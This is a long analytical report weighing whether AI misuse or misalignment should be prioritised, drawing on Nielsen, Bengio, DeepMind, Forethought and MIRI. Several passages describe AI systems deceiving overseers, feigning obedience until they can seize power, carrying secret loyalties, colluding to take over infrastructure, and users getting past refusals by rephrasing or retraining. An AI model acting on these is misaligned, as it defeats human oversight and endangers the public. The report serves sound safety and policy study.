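# Misuse without known solutions or alignment with partial ones: which should come first?

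## Misuse, misalignment and what counts as a solution

Artificial intelligence can cause serious harm through misuse, in which a person directs a system to do something harmful, or through misalignment, in which the system pursues ends its makers never intended. Money and skilled people are scarce, so anyone who wants to reduce these dangers has to ask which should come first. One argument is that effort should go to misuse because nobody knows how to prevent it, while alignment already has methods that partly work. Most of the terms in this argument need to be defined before anyone can judge it.

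### Misuse, misalignment and the obedient system

Misuse is serious harm that a person or group directs an AI system to cause. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a system might give confident answers that withstand the scrutiny of human overseers, even though it has learned that the answers are wrong. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the human or the AI system has the bad intent, because defences against a hostile person are quite different from defences against a hostile system. Mistakes that neither intended fall outside both categories. For instance, an AI agent that runs a power grid might cause a blackout by burning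 out a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most such cases.

Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's computers, and then defences against both would be relevant.

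Alignment researchers mostly aim at something narrower than the word "alignment" suggests. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is intent alignment, and it holds whether or not what the operator wants is good for anyone else. Christiano compares the system to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can. If the assistant buys apples because they mistakenly think their employer prefers them to oranges, they are still aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano illustrated misalignment with the stock example of a system that works to fill the long-run future with paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. He concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine,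 and he thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down.

Christiano says explicitly that intent alignment leaves open which thing is right, so it doesn't rule out misuse. If an operator wants to shut down a hospital's computers, a system perfectly aligned with that operator will help, and it will be more useful the better it understands what the operator wants. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) apply this point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical future AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They argue that a fully aligned AGI pursues human goals by definition, so it will work towards bad outcomes whenever the relevant humans have thoughtless or malicious goals. They also argue that an operator can carry out a plan through an AGI only if the AGI reliably acts on the operator's goals.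 A would-be dictator, for example, could not rely on a system that pursued its own goals instead. Deliberate misuse therefore requires some degree of alignment, at least on the scale they have in mind.

Alignment can still protect against misuse, depending on whom the system is aligned with. A company that does not want its model used for hacking can train the model to refuse hackers. The refusal frustrates the user but fulfils the developer's intention, so for the developer it is a success of alignment. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, deliberately leaves open whether the intentions and values in question are those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If they are those of society as a whole, most misuse disappears by definition, since a system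 aligned in that sense would refuse a president with a harmful plan as readily as a hacker. But alignment then includes the question of what society wants, which Christiano kept out. In a discussion of *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay by a writer at the AI safety organisation BlueDot Impact, the writer defended the narrow sense on similar grounds, arguing that bundling the problems together makes them harder to work on and that a system could serve its creators very well while being bad for the world.

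### Outsiders and insiders

A model that puts its developer's wishes above its user's is safer when the user is hostile, but not when the developer is. "Misuse" covers both situations, but the proposed answers differ so much that the two kinds of misuse need separate names.

Outsider misuse is misuse by users, thieves or anyone who downloads a model, against its developer's wishes. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's wishes, so their whole programme concerns outsiders. It begins with tests of whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors use for attempts to get round the refusals, restricts the riskiest functions to vetted users and guards the weights against theft. Measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, and account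 checks, are called safeguards. They all assume that the developer wants to keep the capability away from the person asking for it.

Insider misuse is misuse by those who control a powerful system, such as a company's leaders or a government, for instance to seize power. The fullest account of it is Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which deals with systems that outdo the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Even a dictator, its argument begins, depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that replaces them removes the check, and the authors see three ways in which this could lead to a coup:

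- A leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal to that leader alone.
- The head of an AI company could have the company's systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after.
- A handful of executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves, as planners, hackers and weapons designers.

A filter that stops a hacker is little use against a chief executive who can have it switched off, so Forethought's proposals differ considerably from DeepMind's. They include written rules that a model must not assist a coup, independent audits for secret loyalties, computer security that holds even against senior executives, access to the strongest capabilities for several independent parties, and more than one supplier for military AI. The two sets of proposals overlap somewhat, because a model that reliably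 refuses harmful requests from everyone forces a plotter to obtain a version without refusals, which a company can guard. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while gaining power. But it argues that no single person can remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and that a leader who never sees a clear opening may never think of trying.

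Secret loyalties are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. A model with a secret loyalty is misaligned from the perspective of nearly everyone at the company, but it obeys the person who planted the loyalty. Because that person directs the harm, secret loyalties belong with insider misuse.

The claim that "misuse has no solution" may therefore be true of one kind of misuse and false of the other. There are many working countermeasures, whatever their quality, against misuse by a commercial chatbot's customers, while those against misuse by a head of state are mainly proposals. The case that misuse by outsiders has no solution is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, than for models that stay on their developers' servers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, that its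 safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody monitors them.

### Known solutions, partial solutions and what they leave over

A method or institution counts as a known solution if there is good reason to think that applying it would reduce a risk to an acceptable level. It need not be certain to work, but it must be more than a promising idea.

Good reason to think so might come from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to cause severe harm or, if it has the capability, that its defences have withstood a red team, a group whose job is to break them. They acknowledge that although red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, estimating overall risk from that difficulty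 needs more research.

Measurement alone cannot determine an acceptable level of risk. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and risk tolerance as the level of risk a person or organisation is willing to take on. Two people can agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree about whether it is a solution, because one will tolerate a small chance of a catastrophe and the other will not. Lacking a method is also different from failing to use one. *Alignment is not all you need* argues that, with rivals racing to deploy, even a working alignment technique might never be put in place properly.

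A partial solution measurably reduces a risk in some conditions, but nobody has shown that it holds for more capable systems or determined adversaries. Refusal training is a partial solution to outsider misuse. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attacks designed to draw harmful output from models had become more difficult, but users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The original argument's contrast therefore fails if it means that methods exist for alignment but not against misuse. It would be more defensible to say that measures against misuse fail under pressure from people trying to defeat them, while alignment methods do not, or not yet. But alignment methods also come under pressure, because supervising a system gets harder the further its abilities exceed the supervisor's, as Shah and colleagues note.

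Several partial solutions can sometimes add up to a known one. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using independent layers so that if one fails, another still works. If each of three layers lets through one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through. Much of the disagreement about how good the existing defences are is about how independent their failures are.

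Residual risk is the risk that remains after people have applied existing solutions. It can be large where partial solutions exist and small where there are none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misalignment carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and existing methods cut it to 6 per cent, while some form of misuse carries a 2 per cent chance and nothing reduces it. The misuse is then the smaller problem, even though it has no solution. If the starting figures were swapped, it would be the larger one. We therefore cannot tell which problem is larger from the number of available methods unless we also know how large each risk was to begin with.

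### What follows from having, or lacking, a solution

People who compare causes usually consider importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little work people are already doing). Some funders combine the three in a formula, but even used loosely, they show why the lack of known solutions to misuse and the partial solutions to alignment could each count for or against putting that problem first.

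The lack of a known solution to misuse could be a reason to work on it, since the harm is coming regardless and a first useful idea could be very valuable. It could also be a reason not to, because there may be no solution to find. A problem can lack a solution because few people have studied it or because everyone who tried to solve it failed, and the lack is a reason to start only in the first case.

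The partial solution is just as ambiguous. It may show that alignment work is productive and that more would help, or it may suggest that alignment has enough people and that a newcomer would add more elsewhere. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky treats hope as a reason to continue. He focuses mainly on misaligned AI because he thinks the risk is significant and underrated, and because he sees "significant hopes" of avoiding it. Someone who believed that alignment already had all the talent it could use would take the same hopes as a reason to work on something else.

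People also disagree about which of the two problems lacks a solution. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a view, common in AI safety circles, that reverses the premise of this report's title. On this view, existing tools, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can handle most misuse, and better protection for critical infrastructure can deal with much of the rest, whereas people have worked on misalignment for years and still aren't sure how to solve it. The essay objects that sorting the problems this way hides the concentration of power, which would remain even if alignment were solved. The reversed view is therefore most plausible for misuse by outsiders.

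All of this assumes that the two problems compete, which they could do in two ways. In a trade-off in resources, money or people given to one problem are not available for the other. A researcher who spends the year testing filters for questions about pathogens does not spend it studying deception in models. A bigger budget eases this kind of conflict. In a trade-off in effects, success on one problem makes the other worse, and no budget removes the conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, a trade-off in effects that they call the AGI alignment dilemma, though they also hold that some approaches to alignment could avoid it. Work on one problem may also help with the other. DeepMind's plans include monitoring and access control against both hostile users and misaligned models, so work on either measure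 may help with both problems. A person can accept that resources are scarce and deny that the aims conflict, or the reverse, but many arguments about priority shift from one claim to the other.

Some people would put misuse first because it has no known solution, while alignment is already making progress. Others would put alignment first, either because partial progress shows that further work will be worthwhile or because they think misalignment is the problem that still lacks a solution. A third group refuses to choose because they think the two dangers are too closely connected for either to wait safely.

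## The case for putting misuse first

The case for putting misuse first combines three separately developed arguments. Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute who has also written a book on neural networks, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the danger of advanced AI lies in the power it confers, whoever ends up with it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped found modern deep learning, thinks he can see how to keep AI systems under control, but not yet how to stop people from using them to seize power. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people can misuse weak AI systems before any are strong enough to escape. The argument that follows is a reconstruction, and none of the three accepts every step of it.

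1. Advanced AI will give whoever directs it great power to destroy or to dominate. All three hold this.
2. Some people will use that power for catastrophic ends, and guarding individual models won't stop them all. Nielsen argues for this at length, and Bengio agrees where the aim is to seize power.
3. Nobody has a known solution to this danger. Nielsen and Bengio both think the necessary institutions are missing.
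4. Alignment has partial solutions, or at least a promising route to one. Bengio has become confident of this. Nielsen grants that current techniques make AI products behave better.
5. Companies will pay for alignment without outside help, but they have no comparable incentive to pay for society's defences. This is Nielsen's claim.
6. Catastrophic misuse will become possible before AI systems can escape control. Only the LessWrong essay depends on this.
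7. More work on misuse would reduce the danger. The LessWrong essay is optimistic about this, Nielsen much less so.

The conclusion is that the next researcher, or the next million dollars, should go to misuse.

Misuse has no known solution and alignment has partial ones, but this doesn't by itself show that more work on misuse would help, because misuse may have no solution. The claim about companies gives an individual a reason to choose misuse, since it implies that alignment will progress without them. However, if more work on misuse would achieve nothing, the case for putting it first fails even if everything else in the list is true.

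### Power and the vulnerable world

Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly any cognitive task and can act in the physical world. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system to design a deadly virus and help release it, then works through the replies a sceptic might make.

Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that some people really do want the world to end. The Japanese cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. Its leaders went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it, and their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people. Most groups like this have been less competent than Aum, and Nielsen worries that ASI would supply the competence they lack. It doesn't reassure him that the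 relevant facts are already in the scientific literature, because much of an outstanding scientist's work is putting such facts together.

The reply Nielsen respects most is that society will protect itself by other means. Governments can control the equipment that synthesises DNA, screen orders for viral sequences and use the police and intelligence services, with ASI to help them. People have handled most earlier technologies this way, allowing innovation and fixing problems as they arose. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but doubts that it can last once discoveries come much faster than institutions adapt.

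Behind this doubt is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2019. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the definition. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three things characterise that condition:

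- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People and states have the usual human variety of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nothing known beforehand guaranteed that a bomb would require so much effort. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that it did.

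Nielsen fears a more extreme possibility, a "recipe for ruin" that is cheap and simple to make and could end humanity. Bostrom's hypothesis, by contrast, could be true because of an expensive technology. Nielsen uses fire as a small-scale model. One person can start a fire at no cost, while the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and Bostrom regards the truth of his own hypothesis as an open question. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks it very likely that ASI would find one, but he concedes that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their training and that a few examples rarely change them. He now prefers to treat the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they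 plausibly could, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

This version is easier to defend because it relies on a trend and doesn't require a single fatal discovery. But it proves only that a world becoming more vulnerable needs more defences, not whether those defences should come before alignment. That choice hardly fits Nielsen's view, because he counts a rogue ASI as one recipe for ruin among others.

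### Why guards on models may not hold

Alignment would solve the problem if every powerful system refused to help the cultist, but Nielsen thinks that situation would be unstable. He argues that unrestricted systems are intrinsically easier to build than guarded ones. Their goal, to understand reality as deeply as possible, is clear and can be tested against reality. A guarded system also needs rules about which truths are too dangerous to share, and people disagree about those rules and keep revising them. Armed forces, many open-source groups and people who object to censorship on principle will want unrestricted systems, and they can reuse the techniques that produced the guarded ones.

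Nielsen's 2026 example is Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. The developers left out all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model was extremely poor at generating viruses that infect people. But the institute released the model and its training code openly, and the developers warned that further training might get round the precaution. Researchers could also have legitimate reasons to do that training, because gene therapy uses viruses that can infect human cells. Nielsen is nearly certain that the precaution would fail, though he reports no test of it.

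Nielsen compares guarding a model to trying to prevent fires by making matches "safe". Societies control fire through building codes, materials, alarms and inspections rather than by changing matches. He uses "technical alignment" for work on the AI systems themselves and "external alignment" for work on making the surrounding world safe. External alignment has historically been slower and much more expensive.

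The comparison with a match is weakest while only a few organisations can build the strongest systems, because anyone can afford a match. Nielsen accepts that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, and he expects cheap versions to follow. Until then, safeguards on a few well-protected systems could do a lot to prevent misuse by outsiders. But Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that if very few organisations can train the most advanced systems, they will have immense power. High costs therefore shift the concern from misuse by outsiders towards misuse by insiders.

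### Market-supplied safety

The previous arguments are that misuse is dangerous and hard to prevent. Nielsen's argument about markets bears most directly on what an additional person should do. He calls much alignment work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety techniques that companies develop because it serves their short- to medium-term interests.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment appeared earlier, began developing RLHF in the mid-2010s. It later made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots and helped it become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Companies had already seen what could happen without such techniques when Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned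 from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust.

Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when customers are harmed quickly and can see the cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because crashes are so costly for airlines and manufacturers. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on third parties, as with pollution. He expects many of the harms of ASI to be the kind that markets handle badly. A company that sells an AI system for designing medicines will take credit for the medicines but is unlikely to accept responsibility when someone else uses the same know-how to design a pathogen.

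There are two separate objections to alignment work. The first is that a person who takes an alignment job adds little if the company would have filled it anyway. The second is that techniques that make AI systems obedient and presentable also make them easier to sell, which attracts money and speeds up the race to more dangerous capabilities. Nielsen says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

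Both objections assume that the alignment work companies pay for is the work that matters. Companies clearly profit from models that follow instructions. It is less clear that they profit from finding out whether a future model is only pretending to follow them, especially if the answer would delay a product. Bengio's research is a counterexample to the claim that the market supplies alignment, because his non-profit, LawZero, relies on philanthropy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said that the leading companies concentrate on small changes to their current methods because they are so afraid of falling behind.

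The market also provides some protection against misuse, because a chatbot that helps a poisoner is bad for business, and Nielsen counts refusing dangerous requests as part of technical alignment. His argument is therefore a reason to prioritise whatever the market neglects, which is not the same as misuse. By that reasoning, an unfashionable alignment project could come before a better filter for a commercial chatbot.

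### Nielsen's own conclusion

Nielsen argues that whether an ASI escapes control is not fundamental to whether ASI threatens humanity. He thinks treating loss of control as fundamental has done damage, because people who find rogue machines implausible dismiss the whole risk, while people who take them seriously go into alignment and neglect everything else. He knows that readers take him to be worried about misuse and not about rogue AI, and he replies that he is "emphatically not" saying so. In a footnote he allows that this description is "in some sense literally true" but thinks it misses the point, because how people approach one danger strongly affects the other.

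In a June 2025 postscript he criticises the reasoning that he thinks leads many technical people there: "alignment seems tractable; therefore it's what I'll do". He considers this a good rule for most large problems, because if many people each take a piece they can solve, together they may solve the whole problem even though nobody sees how to solve all of it. He thinks the rule fails here because alignment is only a subsidiary goal. A swimmer with weak arms who wants to reach the Olympics should strengthen them, but one who only lifts weights will eventually get worse at swimming. Similarly, progress on alignment is progress towards safety only if it doesn't make the rest of the problem harder.

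Nielsen also suggests that people find the inference attractive because the work is enjoyable, pays extremely well and earns their friends' approval. That may explain why some of them believe it, but it isn't evidence that they're mistaken. The logical objection is better: effort on a tractable problem will produce results, but those results may not reduce the overall danger. It is even harder to tell whether work on misuse reduces the danger, because there are fewer results to examine.

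Nielsen doesn't know what people should do instead ("I wish I knew"), but he suggests judging a piece of work by whether it makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, above all in governance and defence. He favours differential technological development, Bostrom's name for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He is also interested in surveillance that limits what the watchers can learn, for instance by using encryption when companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. But he concedes that such work will increasingly depend on AI and so may strengthen the companies anyway. Eight months after the postscript, he still thought that nobody was anywhere near a convincing programme. He continues because he thinks disasters could suddenly make unrealistic ideas realistic, so someone should have them ready.

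Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works at Astera, raised an objection that Nielsen takes seriously. If one system or organisation came to dominate all the others (a "singleton"), nobody else could build an unguarded rival, and everything would depend on whether the dominant system was aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market will probably always supply it well. He admits the issue is complicated, since he thinks alignment work has probably hastened a singleton while also making one less likely. The objection shows how much his case depends on there being many builders. But misuse would still be a risk under a singleton, because an obedient one would serve whoever controlled it.

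### The argument from order

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* dates from when GPT-4 was still a future system. Its author begins from the observation that AI improves in steps, and that each step soon spreads from a research group to everyone else. OpenAI built its image generator DALL-E so that users couldn't make pornography or pictures of famous people. When the open model Stable Diffusion appeared, both were among the first things people made with it. The author expects the same with more dangerous abilities and argues as follows:

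1. Misalignment becomes a serious problem only when a system's output is too difficult for people to check thoroughly.
2. Deliberate harm requires less capability, so it becomes a serious problem earlier.
3. Humanity must therefore survive deliberate harm before it can face catastrophic misalignment at all.
4. Methods that prevent deliberate harm will also make misalignment easier to prevent.

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI at 15 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The author says this figure depends on an unstated assumption that humanity has already survived misuse, and that the unconditional chance is well below 5 per cent. The unconditional chance is lower because a catastrophe of misuse may come first, the effort to prevent misuse may make alignment easier, or misuse may prove so hard to control that AI research slows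 or stops. Only the first of these is bad news, so the lower figure doesn't show that misuse is the larger threat.

The order of the two risks also matters less than the author supposes. Let *m* be the chance that misuse destroys civilisation and *a* the chance that misalignment later does so if civilisation survives misuse. The chance of surviving both is (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*). If *a* is 15 per cent, taking one percentage point off *m* raises the chance of survival by 0.85 points. Taking one point off *a* raises it by 0.95 points if *m* is 5 per cent, but by only 0.7 points if *m* is 30 per cent. Taking a point off misuse therefore helps more only when misuse is the larger risk, and this would be equally true if misalignment came first. Order does matter for scheduling, since work on the later problem can wait unless that problem also takes longer to solve.

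Commenters on the essay also argued that misuse of weaker systems can pre-empt a later catastrophe only if it is itself an existential catastrophe. One didn't see how a system short of superintelligence could cause one. Civilisation would survive fake pictures and even terrorist attacks, and could still deal with the next problem. A defender of the argument imagined someone telling every new model to become superintelligent and then destroy humanity, and suggested that this would succeed at least a little earlier than an accident would. The critic replied that it would succeed at almost the same time, so preventing it would gain little extra time for alignment.

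The critic has the stronger argument unless one of Nielsen's cheap recipes for ruin exists, in which case a system well short of superintelligence might be enough. The argument from order therefore establishes an existential risk only if the vulnerable world hypothesis, or something like it, is true. Events also have not shown a long gap between misuse and alignment problems. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from early 2026, Bengio cited the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks, allegedly by a group with Chinese state backing. The interview also noted early signs of deception in frontier models.

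The claim that preventing misuse will also prevent misalignment met a different objection. A system that never does harm, even when a cunning adversary orders it to, must not cause harm for reasons of its own and must recognise or exclude people with bad intentions. Alignment researchers already study the first requirement as the control problem. According to this objection, anyone who solves misuse inside the model has therefore had to solve alignment too. Preventing misuse outside the model, for example by screening DNA orders, can avoid that difficulty but teaches little about how to align AI systems.

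The essay's author is also more hopeful about misuse than the argument for putting it first allows. The author notes that people have long used law and custom to stop one another from doing harm with knives, guns and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons. If that experience carries over to AI, misuse is the problem that has partial solutions.

### If a political or a technical solution came free

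In the same discussion, some commenters asked which problem they would solve by magic. Button A would make every government strongly committed to coordinating on AGI, with alignment as civilisation's first priority, but wouldn't improve alignment technology. With Button B, people would stay as they are, but an alien would give them a program that aligns any AGI in a way the recipient would ultimately find satisfactory.

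The commenter who proposed the choice preferred A, the coordinated world, because in B the owner of the alien program would still have to persuade a company building a profit-maximising superintelligence to stop and install it. Another commenter preferred B because the solution would already exist, whereas the coordinated world would still have to find one. This commenter put A's chance of success at 95 to 99.9 per cent and B's at close to 100. The first replied that only the program's recipient would have the solution, and that a company would use it only if it worried about the risk, believed it needed help and was organised enough to act. The supporter of B thought this too gloomy, since people with very different values can still cooperate to avoid dying.

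The choice is a good test of whether a technical solution would be enough, but it doesn't quite compare misuse with misalignment. Button A directs the world's cooperation towards alignment, and neither button removes the people who want to do harm. Both problems may depend on political agreement, so someone could prefer A and still think misalignment is the greater danger.

### Bengio's political problem

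Bengio had drawn a similar contrast in 2024. He wrote that nobody knew how to make a superhuman system behave as its developers intended, and that even if somebody found out, the world would still lack political institutions to prevent people from abusing the system's power. He called the political task the coordination problem. He thought that if it were solved perfectly, solving alignment would no longer be absolutely necessary, because humanity could refrain from any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrollable system. Solving alignment would not remove the need for coordination in the same way. But perfect coordination is an idealisation, and Bengio immediately acknowledged that humanity consists of billions of people with competing interests.

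At that time Bengio regarded both problems as unsolved. In January 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is developing. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. It could check each action that another AI proposed and block any whose probability of causing harm exceeded a limit that people had set. But Bengio warned that a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

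He explained the contrast on the World Economic Forum's podcast that month. He believed a technical solution existed, though there might not be time to build it, and he was "less optimistic" about the politics. Even if developers could make a system safe and keep it away from people who wanted to build bombs, he said, someone could still use it to seize power. It could help them develop weapons, influence public opinion and make a dictatorship permanent. He saw very little political will for the international coordination he thought necessary.

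In April he told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control. His reason was that he could now see a way to avoid loss of control, at least when nobody intended it. This is very close to the argument that misuse should come first because alignment has better prospects, but it rests on an estimate of the risk that remains, not just on misuse lacking a solution.

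That estimate relies heavily on a system that nobody has built at full scale. Bengio had worked out mathematical conditions under which the chance of an AI doing harm on its own would be vanishingly small, but he had not yet published them when he gave the interview. He had told Goldman that his confidence was unusual among people who worry about catastrophic AI risks. When Transformer's interviewer asked whether researchers could solve alignment before transformative AI arrived, he answered, "I really don't know." Even if the guarantees held, they would not cover misuse. A person could deliberately cause a loss of control by removing the guardrail or telling a system to fend for itself.

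To address the political problem, Bengio proposes a coalition of countries, initially democracies, that would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He considers a coalition safer than a single company or government because it would be harder for one bad leader to capture. He also wants more research into how rivals such as the United States and China could verify that each was keeping an agreement. He still works on alignment, and told 80,000 Hours that he spends all his time outside policy work on Scientist AI, because even a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is unacceptable to him.

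## The case for putting alignment first

Bengio's reason for working on alignment would hold even if misuse were the larger danger. Most people who put alignment first go further and deny that alignment is closer to being solved than misuse. They also think progress on misuse is worth little if alignment fails.

### Which problem lacks a solution

The claim that misuse has no known solution while alignment has partial ones may be the wrong way round. The sorting that *Alignment is not all you need* reports has three entries, all about advanced AI, by which its author means systems that can do what most remote workers do:

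- Malfunctions will largely resolve themselves as systems become more competent.
- For misuse, the entry reads: "We can tackle most of these threats with existing interventions". It adds that AI could itself help to make society more resilient, and that the most capable models might have safeguards that nobody can remove.
- The entry for misalignment begins "Oh boy. This is tough". People may have to solve fundamental problems in machine learning, decision theory and philosophy, quickly.

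If this classification is right, anyone who wants to work on the problem without a solution should choose alignment, so the argument for putting misuse first supports putting alignment first instead.

But the sorting uses different standards for the two problems. Its view of misuse is based on tools that people already use against familiar threats, and its view of misalignment on what it would take to align systems that nobody has built. Nielsen's case has the opposite fault. He fears misuse involving superintelligence, but the alignment techniques he credits with some success are those in today's products. A fair comparison is less decisive, because both problems have partial solutions for today's systems and neither has a known solution for superintelligent ones. Bengio does compare the future forms of both problems, but his optimism about alignment depends on an unproven design.

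The essay also acknowledges a "huge divergence" in views on how hard alignment is. Some people think it is nearly impossible, some think it is feasible but researchers are working in the wrong places, and others think it is easy.

The best reply for those who put misuse first comes from the same essay, whose author presents the sorting to criticise it. The first group to obtain advanced AI could gain military, economic and political dominance, and the author asks how anyone would enforce regulations against a group with overwhelmingly better technology. This is arguably misuse, but existing interventions don't address it. The police and intelligence services that stop bioterrorists work for governments, so they offer little protection against a government that misuses AI.

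### The argument that everything depends on alignment

Some people think misuse can wait even if it has no solution. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay by the chief executive of Anthropic, treats misuse and misalignment as separate serious dangers. In the LessWrong discussion of it, one commenter was not too worried about bad actors getting AI because misalignment is so bad and so difficult. The commenter allowed that bad actors might become a problem immediately if someone solved misalignment. The reasoning behind this view goes roughly as follows:

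1. If people build a superhuman system and fail to align it, it will take over, whoever built it and whatever they wanted.
2. Preventing misuse therefore saves nobody unless alignment succeeds.
3. A person can misuse a superhuman system only if it does what that person wants, so misuse on this scale becomes possible only once alignment has succeeded.
4. Alignment should therefore come first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, defends the first step at length in *The Problem* (2025). MIRI compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which has no feelings about its opponent but pursues a win relentlessly and changes its plans whenever something gets in the way. A system that could pursue long-term goals in the real world as effectively would treat people as obstacles if they tried to change its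 goals or shut it down. It would also have reason to acquire power and resources, because these help with almost any goal.

MIRI thinks humanity would lose the resulting contest. It imagines the system as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week, although experiments would slow them down. MIRI concludes that the builder of such a system wouldn't have it the way a country has a weapon, because "the ASI has you." This would be equally true of a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship.

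The second step needs more defence, because some protection against misuse would also help against a rogue system. Laboratories that refuse to synthesise dangerous DNA block orders from a rogue system as well as from a cultist. In the LessWrong discussion of Nielsen's essay, one commenter objected that a takeover doesn't require an exotic weapon. Companies and governments might deploy AI in robots much like today's and let it run more and more of their infrastructure. If all the systems colluded, they could one day deprive people of basic necessities, and DNA screening would not prevent it.

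The commenter expected Nielsen to answer that the AI itself would then be the world-destroying technology, but thought this would stretch the vulnerable world hypothesis, which usually concerns technologies that need few resources. Bostrom's version, unlike Nielsen's, isn't limited to such technologies. The objection shows that defences against particular weapons would be insufficient, but not that all social defences would fail, since a society could also limit how much of its infrastructure it hands over to AI.

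The argument fails at the third step, because a system too weak to take over can still be strong enough to help cause a catastrophe. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, police found that the cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough sarin to kill more than four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. An assistant wouldn't have to be superhuman to supply some of the competence the cult lacked.

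Nielsen also cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues. They found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. The study doesn't show that anyone could have carried out an attack. But the model posed no risk of taking over the world, so the risk it did pose didn't depend on whether anyone had solved alignment for superintelligence.

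People might be able to misuse even a superhuman system that isn't aligned, because misuse requires obedience, and temporary obedience may be enough. MIRI argues that a misaligned system's obvious strategy would be to behave well until it could seize power. Until then, it would presumably obey a dictator as convincingly as it would anyone else.

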